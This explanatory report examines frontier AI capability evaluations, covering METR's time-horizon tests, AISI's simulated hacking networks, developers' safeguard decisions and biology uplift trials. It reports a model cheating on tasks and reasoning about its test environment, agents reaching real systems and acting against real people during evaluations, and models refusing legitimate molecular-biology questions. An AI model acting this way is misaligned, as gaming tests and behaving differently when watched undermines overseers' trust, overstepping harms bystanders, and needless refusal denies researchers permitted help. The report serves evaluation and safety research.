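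An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different answers. A model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts (two successes out of four) and 80% if cheating counts as success. Depending on the scoring rule, the tester could place the model's horizon below, at or above the length of these tasks.

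All three rules depend on a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed, but a model may cheat on a task it could have solved, so this rule can understate a dangerous ability. It does, however, avoid giving a model credit for finding the answer key. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model would have succeeded. Getting round a test environment takes skill, possibly of a worrying kind, but it doesn't show that the model could have written the software the task required.

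Discarding the cheating attempts is fair only if the model cheats at random. If it cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining attempts make it look too capable. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Every rule depends on METR catching the cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as an ordinary success.

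The solution is to repair the tasks and run them again to collect new data, but even that may not produce a stable number. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and a model may find another shortcut after one is removed.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement was reasonable, but METR was no longer relying on its own test to rule out the capability. Some of the evidence came from OpenAI, the model's developer, which also had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

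Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may not reflect what it would do elsewhere. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

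### AISI's simulated networks

AISI tests hacking partly with short exercises that each require a particular skill. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI. But a real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to carry out the whole attack. To test this, AISI built a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers can attack safely. The range, called The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

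Early in 2026, the best result on AISI's first range was an average of 16 steps. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. About a month later, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The Decoder described AISI's test environment as saturated.

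A range can go from unsolved to solved quickly partly because small improvements at each step compound over a long sequence. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its attempts. Raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of completed attempts, from 30% to 60%. Ten attempts are too few to measure that change well, because the difference between three successes and six could be luck.

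AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI wrote on 1 December, in a post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

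Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short one more. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This gap is far too large to be luck, but 12 successes in 12 runs don't prove that a model will always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in twenty.

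GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes.

### What a completed range leaves open

The Zero Energy result shows that these models can find their way through an unfamiliar, fairly well-protected network without human help. It is much weaker evidence of what they could do against a company whose staff are watching for intruders. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, so nobody investigated alerts or disconnected computers. It had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on, and AISI had switched off one standard protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The models also had one narrow goal, to obtain an administrator's credentials.

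A setup error made the starting point easier than AISI intended by giving the models access to internal systems, though without any login details. The runs are therefore little evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside, which is a large part of many real attacks. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking.

Other features of the test, such as the lack of internet access, probably held the models back. AISI says that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results, and it describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". It did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

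Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks by themselves. But he said the results were not proof that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Both can be true because many companies don't have a hardened network or a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

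That possibility makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy less reassuring than a failure on The Last Ones would have been, because a model that can't solve Zero Energy may still be able to break into an ordinary business.

### Longer tasks, stronger defences and real work

In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

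These tasks give METR room to measure further progress, and they test a kind of judgement that the old suite mostly left out, but they are harder to score. A program can check whether code runs, but deciding whether an evaluation is useful takes an expert's time, and another expert may disagree. The human times for the longest tasks are still estimates, which was one of the main weaknesses of the old suite.

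Hacking tests are changing in a similar way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of security challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top tier, Elite, so the test can still measure improvement. But both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels don't match how hard the challenges are for models. A model could therefore start solving Elite challenges sooner than the label implies.

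AISI plans to test Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which should separate the ability to break in from the ability to move around afterwards. It also intends to isolate the range more strictly. Agents under evaluation have reached real systems while trying to score well, and AISI paused its own highest-risk hacking tests after an incident in which agents acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that by the start of October AISI had tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. These precautions are necessary, but they make the tests less realistic, because a real attacker would have internet access. AISI had originally given it to its agents for that reason.

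Evaluators have also begun to study what models do in ordinary work. METR spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and published its findings in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure came from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves little weight. The progress estimate is more careful, but it comes from benchmark scores, so even this study partly depends on fixed tests.

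Company data can also make models look less capable than a task suite does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that records of internal use at OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart would suggest. He finds that the length of tasks models could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. METR has also found that models do worse on messy tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole work instead of running an automatic check.

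This is a good reason to doubt that a 16-hour horizon means a model can replace a researcher for two days, but it is less reassuring about hacking. An intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, so hacking resembles METR's automatically checked tasks more than much office work does. Records of employees' daily use also don't show what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

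Studies of real work are also slow. The Anthropic study took 11 weeks, while METR needs at least one or two weeks to run its time-horizon suite on a new model. The study also required access that Anthropic could have refused.

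## How developers decided once tests could no longer rule out danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The company hadn't established that the model could help someone build a weapon, but its tests could no longer rule that out. OpenAI made the same kind of decision about biology in July 2025 and about hacking in February 2026.

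Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every earlier model had run under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic required ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Ho and Berg consider OpenAI's "High" level in biology and Google DeepMind's CCL-1 roughly the same threshold. The next levels up, including OpenAI's "Critical", apply to models that could help well-resourced experts.

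### Why Claude Opus 4 got stronger safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it explained that an inconclusive result was enough to trigger ASL-3 under its policy. The results in its system card were mixed. In two long virology tasks, the model had to plan a workflow and write the laboratory protocols for it. A score above 80% would be a sign that it had crossed the threshold, and a score below 50% would help rule that out. With five attempts allowed, it scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. On 33 questions about biological weapons, the model beat experts on 17, one fewer than the previous model and far short of Anthropic's threshold of 27, but Anthropic had little confidence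 in the marking.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, under ASL-2. It scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, so it had also passed the 50% threshold, and Anthropic had to rely on other evidence to justify that decision. Deloitte's specialists thought it clearly less capable than Claude Opus 4, and it helped people less in a planning trial. That is a reasonable basis for a decision, but it shows that staff were already weighing the results against one another instead of applying each threshold mechanically.

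Anthropic also ruled out ASL-4, which covers substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. The evidence was weaker than the company's confidence suggests. It included two days of conversations between one outside expert and the model, and six computational biology tasks. On two of the six tasks, at least one model did not score clearly below the rule-out threshold. Anthropic found that models could sometimes do well on these tasks by looking up published work, so the high scores may have overstated their ability.

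Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes separate AI models, called classifiers, that read users' conversations as they happened and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on invented examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests. The classifiers were meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, phrasings that reliably get round a model's safeguards. The company also paid outsiders to look for such jailbreaks, monitored conversations after the fact, and allowed exemptions for organisations it had vetted.

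Other measures protected the model's weights. Anthropic required two people to approve access to them and limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them out. But that same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, according to the policy's published history (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

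### The weapon-acquisition trial

The planning trial is the most informative of these tests because it involved people. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic compares its models with the internet because it is the easiest alternative for people to reach. Each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric that Anthropic hasn't published.

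The table shows the average scores. Anthropic stated its two thresholds only as multiples of the control group's score, so the percentages in the last two rows are the control group's 25% multiplied by those numbers.

| | Score | Multiple of control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |
| Most uplift Anthropic considered acceptable | 70% | 2.8 |
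| Uplift that would create significant additional risk | 125% | 5 |

The last row puzzled Ho and Berg. Anthropic didn't say whether a score could exceed 100%. If 100% was the maximum, even a group that wrote only perfect plans would have scored just four times as high as the control group, and no result could have crossed the upper threshold. A fivefold rise is possible on such a scale only if the control group averages 20% or less.

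Anthropic offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which it didn't explain either. Ho and Berg suggest that this might be the gain divided by the score with the model. That would make it the same threshold written differently, because a rise from 1 to 5 is a gain of 4, and 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. If raw uplift instead means the difference between the two scores, the group with the model would have needed to score 105%.

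The upper threshold did not affect the outcome, however. Claude Opus 4's result, 2.53 times the control group's score, was within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the lower threshold to rule out ASL-3.

That was the right decision with groups this small. If each group had nine people and the 13 points are the standard deviation among individuals, the standard error of each average is about 4.3 points, and the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.75 to 3.6. If the 13 points are instead a margin of error on the average, the range is wider. The multiple is also very sensitive to the control group's score. If that group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have counted as an uplift of 3.15, well above the acceptable limit.

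The trial is good evidence that Claude Opus 4 helped people write better plans than they could with the internet alone, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could have carried out those plans. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, and nobody had to obtain materials or do any laboratory work. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are substantially weaker stand-ins for real attacks, and that it relied on a probabilistic model to estimate the practical effect of the measured uplift.

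Even so, few developers had anything comparable. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) compares seven developers and lists this trial for Anthropic but none for the other six, which include OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ho and Berg mention older trials at OpenAI and Meta, but those tested earlier models.

### OpenAI's precautions in biology and hacking

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company would treat the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

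Web access made the test results harder to interpret. OpenAI warned that some scores could overstate the model's ability, because it may have found answers online instead of working them out. This is a problem for measuring how well a model reasons, but it matters less for judging danger, because a novice benefits from a correct answer wherever it came from.

OpenAI responded by having the model refuse suspicious requests and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI used almost identical wording about GPT-5 the next month. By February 2026 it was treating all its recent models as High in biology, including those built for programming.

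By the time of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI was counting refusals as correct answers when it decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. If a model refuses 30% of the questions and answers half of the rest correctly, it scores 65% instead of 35%. This keeps a cautious model from looking ignorant, but it makes some models look more capable than they are. OpenAI had also written a test of 156 questions about laboratory procedures that aren't available online. It set an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts.

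In the same system card, OpenAI extended the precaution to hacking. A model is High in this area if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm in such ways and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced software flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose one test for each skill, and a model that failed any of them could be ruled out as High. Earlier models had all failed at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.

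OpenAI called this result "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. One of the three tests used contest puzzles with a set route to the solution, another, CVE-Bench, covered only web applications, and the third used a simulated network without defenders.

The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI had said it expected models to cross the threshold soon. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI used to test consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be luck. A company that uses pass marks will always have some cases like this, but the different labels don't show that one model was safe and the other dangerous.

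Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.3-Codex on X as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", but the company said more cautiously that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level (Fortune, 2026). Its safeguards included automated monitoring and a programme that reserved the most advanced abilities for trusted users. Later in 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model had reached the Critical level in hacking.

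### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic faced the same problem with AI research in February 2026, but decided differently. Its AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted in its policy history that ruling out that capability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

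METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do a junior researcher's job rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees. From that conclusion, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model would automate research of any kind.

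The survey can capture things a benchmark misses, because Anthropic's researchers know what a junior colleague does all week and had used the model for real work. But they work for the company whose release depends on their answers. People who work together may also share blind spots, so the 16 responses could amount to far fewer independent opinions. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the survey, though they could rerun a public benchmark.

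Inconclusive tests had led Anthropic to add safeguards for Claude Opus 4, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it relied on staff judgement to say that the model remained below the threshold. Anthropic had already done some of what crossing the threshold would have required. It was using ASL-3 security, and it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. These measures narrowed the difference between the two decisions and reduced the damage that a mistaken result from the staff survey could have done.

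In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He believed the formal tests could no longer reveal much, and added that "everyone else's system is worse than this one".

Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after that admission in the policy history. *Section 2* explains that the new version puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. The new version distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is at CB-1.

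The new approach also lets Anthropic judge a model by comparing it with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Such comparisons are easier than absolute judgements because both models can take the same tests, but they provide little reassurance if the company misjudged the earlier model.

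### Whether precaution needs proof

NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. Its *Risky Business* calls the decision an example of the precaution that new technologies need. Ho and Berg took a similar view of Claude Opus 4. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought the possibility plausible enough to make Anthropic's use of ASL-3 "largely justified".

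The case for acting early depends on how much worse it is to leave out safeguards that were needed than to add ones that weren't. Suppose an attack made possible by a model would cost $10 billion, and safeguards costing $50 million a year would stop half of such attacks. The safeguards are worth paying for if the chance of such an attack is above 1% a year. They can therefore be justified without proof that the model is dangerous, as long as tests can't show that the chance is below 1%.

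But the tests can't show that the chance is above 1% either. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 biology PhDs a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. If the real chance is 0.01%, the safeguards in the example cost a hundred times what they save. They become worthwhile if the attack could start a pandemic costing $1 trillion. The argument therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst case would be, which none of the tests measures.

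A more serious objection is that such a precaution may never end. Anthropic said it could remove the ASL-3 protections if it later found that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. But if every new model passes the available tests, developers will be unable to rule out danger in any of them, and the level will no longer distinguish one model from another. OpenAI's blanket use of High in biology suggests this has already happened.

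Supporters of precaution can answer that the decision reflects the available evidence, and that better evidence could overturn it. A large trial in which novices did no better with a model than without one would be a good reason to relax the safeguards. A model could also still come out below the threshold in 2025, as Claude Sonnet 4 did at Anthropic. This answer is convincing only if developers say in advance which result would change their minds. Anthropic did so for some of its tests, but a threshold of 125% does little to make the answer convincing.

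### Who bears the cost

Developers' precautions also hinder biologists with no interest in weapons. In September 2026, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026) described asking several models to research a method for preparing patient samples for DNA sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while all four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, scored the best answers at 85% and Claude Opus 5's at 75%. This is a single question, marked by the person who wrote it, but Constantinides and Quick say that such refusals are common and erratic.

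Most of the conversations that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless, because harmless conversations far outnumber malicious ones. If ten out of a million conversations about biology are malicious, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will block nine or ten malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic said that it had reduced false alarms considerably before release and expected them to affect only a narrow range of conversations. It could reduce them further without giving up the precaution. Exemptions also help, but Anthropic offered them to organisations it had an established relationship with, and a small university laboratory may not have one.

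The open-weight results cast doubt on the safeguards, because an attacker can switch models as easily as a biologist can. If freely available models offer the same help, the safeguards inconvenience researchers and prevent very little. One question about sample preparation isn't enough to show whether they do. Anthropic is mainly concerned about long projects with many difficult steps, where a gap between models might matter more than it does on a single query. The value of the safeguards depends on that gap, which could close.

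### What outsiders have to take on trust

Ho and Berg's complaint about the acquisition trial is part of a wider one, that outsiders can do little more than trust what developers say about their private tests. Anthropic kept some thresholds and results secret, though it shared its full assessment with outside testing partners. As of June 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't published a clear pass mark for any of their biology tests. Nobody outside Google DeepMind could tell which scores would have put Gemini 2.5 Pro at CCL-1. The company had once aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, but its updated policy dropped those numbers.

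The safeguards are also hard to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's release, notes that the company didn't say whether it had the security measures that High requires, and that a claim to have them would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

Some secrecy is justified, because a full marking scheme for a plan to acquire a biological weapon would help anyone writing such a plan. Developers also have an incentive to declare their models safe, so they are more believable when they accept extra safeguards as a precaution. On that reasoning, outside checking is most needed for the decisions on Claude Sonnet 4 and on Claude Opus 4.6's research ability, where Anthropic concluded that a model was below a threshold.

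However, secrecy doesn't explain all the gaps. Ho and Berg list details that seem harmless to publish, such as how hard the testers worked to bring out a model's abilities and what range of scores was possible, including whether a plan could score more than 100%.

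## Novices working at a computer with and without AI

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by the RAND Corporation in January 2024, reports one of the first experiments on whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in invented scenarios, with up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, and none came close to being workable. With so few teams, the scores are compatible with model access having any effect from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. One of the models refused so many detailed questions that its users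 went back to Google. Differences between the teams seemed to matter more than access to a model. An extra team of people skilled at getting round refusals scored highest, at 5.24, but judging from its chat logs, this was apparently because they read published research carefully.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a larger trial the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and gave those biologists a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4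 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but comparing 25 people with 25 others can reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Walsh (2024) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that critics objected to a correction that made OpenAI's significance test stricter, and that the results would have been significant without it.

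### Fifty-seven novices and eight task sets

Two years later, a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and testing, found a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background, could program in Python, and typically did one long coding task each.

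The study design also differed between the two groups. The ten alternated between tasks with and without AI models, so each person's work with AI could be compared with their own work without it. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 programmers to work either with or without AI. *From Protocol to Pipette* calls the whole study a randomised controlled trial, but that is true only for the programmers.

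In the control condition, people could read anything they found on the web but couldn't use a language model. They had to switch to Google's plain "Web" results to avoid its AI summaries. In the other condition, people could use as many models as they liked, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once an hour, they could also ask Gemini Deep Research to search the web and write a report. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it.

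| Task set | What it tests | Tasks used | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | Designing a virology project in several parts | 1 | 13 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Coding for biology, including laboratory robots | 3 | 5 hours |
| World Class Bio | Rare research knowledge | 20 | 6 hours |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Fixing failed virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
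| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | General research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |

Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. They could stop before the time limit if they had made no real progress since the last check.

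Novices with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. Overall accuracy was just over 17% with models and about 5% without. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. They scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on the human-pathogen set, compared with 31.0%. Experts did better on the molecular biology set, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

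The comparison with experts was unequal, though, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no chatbot, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The result is still striking, because extra time alone helped the control group very little. But it doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot knows more virology than a virologist. With the same models and the same 90 minutes, the experts might well have outscored the novices again.

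### Four times better and still usually wrong

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This doesn't quite match the underlying accuracy rates, since 17% is about three and a half times 5%. The 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If the control group's accuracy were 4.8% and the other group's 17.3%, the odds would be 0.050 and 0.209, and the second is a little over four times the first. The interval they report is for an odds ratio, and for a control group at exactly 5%, it corresponds to an accuracy with models of 12% to 27%.

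Even a correctly calculated ratio can give a very different impression from the absolute gain (the difference in percentage points). The table compares the two for the tasks where Zhang and colleagues report both groups' scores.

| Task set | Control group | With models | Ratio | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 |
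| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

The models helped most on the VCT by ratio, but the absolute gain was far larger on the coding task, where most people with a model succeeded and most without one failed. The VCT ratio was so high mainly because the control group scored only 5.1%, barely better than random guessing. If that group had scored 4%, the ratio would have been 6.9, and if it had scored 7%, the ratio would have been 4.0. The absolute gain would have changed much less, from 24 points to 21.

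This matters because developers have written their safety limits as ratios. In its trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Anthropic treated a score five times the control group's as a sign of significant additional risk. The novices' VCT result would exceed that limit, although they got nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong.

Ratios become even more misleading when a project requires many steps. If someone has to get five independent steps right, each about as hard as an average question in this study, the chance of finishing is about one in three million at 5% accuracy per step and one in 7,000 at 17%. The model makes success about 450 times more likely, but almost everyone who tries still fails. Real projects are easier than this because people can retry a failed step or ask someone for help. Even so, a report of uplift needs to include the absolute rates, because the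 ratio measures only how much difference the model made. Estimating how many people could now succeed requires the rates and some idea of how many people would try.

The absolute gain has a weakness too, because it depends on how the test is marked. Most of the written questions gave no credit for a nearly correct answer, so Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer would have needed to be fully correct. The novices with models were still ahead by that measure on all three of SecureBio's multiple-answer sets, at every half-hourly check. Strict marking therefore does not explain the improvement, though more lenient marking would have raised both groups' scores and probably lowered the ratio.

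### Why models did better without the novices

On most of the sets, a model working alone scored highest. On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the 25.3% scored by novices with model help. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with model help scored 42.2%. Most participants would have scored higher if they had submitted the best model's answers unchanged.

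One reason is that the novices couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Their notes show that most of them tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed doubt about which model to trust. One participant got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini on a point in a VCT question and had to look for outside sources to settle it. A virologist might have seen at once which was right. When novices overrule a model, their own guess is usually worse, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

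The comparison also favors the models somewhat, because it picks the best one after the scores are in, while the participants had to choose in advance and some of their options were weaker. They sent a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest to a range of other models. Some of the gap may therefore come from participants choosing a weaker model rather than using a good one badly.

The most obvious exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with models scored 27.8%. The models alone averaged 10.7%, and the best of them scored 21.1%. This is weak evidence that people improve on what models can do by themselves, although Zhang and colleagues may be right in thinking that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. A few participants found the exact questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.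 They trusted participants not to look at the answers. Participants could also search the web and try several approaches, whereas each model working alone got a single prompt.

The gap between what models can do and what novices get out of them makes harm hard to predict from either model scores or human trials. A model's own score can greatly overstate what a novice will get out of it today. On the molecular biology set, the novices achieved only about half of what the models could do. But a disappointing result in a human trial is also a poor reason to rule out danger, because novices aren't very good at eliciting a model's capabilities and may have used it badly. People could get more out of the same model a year later, once they had learned when to trust it, and the original trial would then understate the danger.

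Trusting the models more would help only up to a point, however. The models working alone still got about half of the molecular biology questions wrong, and someone who always deferred to them would make the same mistakes without noticing. The participants were already overconfident. When those with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. A confident mistake would matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because it could waste weeks of work and the person might never find out which step had gone wrong.

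A benchmark question already contains everything the model needs, so a novice can add little. In practical work, someone has to notice that a culture looks odd, decide that this matters and describe it accurately. Scores on written questions don't measure the value of that contribution, so they can't show that people are a hindrance in general.

### What the study inherits from its questions

All of the study's tasks come from benchmarks, so it has the same main weakness as benchmarks do as evidence of danger. The participants had more time and better tools than in an ordinary benchmark test, but they never had to work out what to ask.

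Long-Form Virology, the set closest to a real project, was the only one on which novices with models didn't do better than the control group. They scored 53.4% and the control group 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that they had given every participant the key published paper, so the task was to interpret information rather than find it. Scale AI offers the same explanation. If it is right, much of the uplift on long projects may come from finding the right source quickly, which could still matter a great deal to a novice who doesn't know the source exists. Models working alone on this task, without the paper, consistently found suitable literature. But with only one such task and about 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

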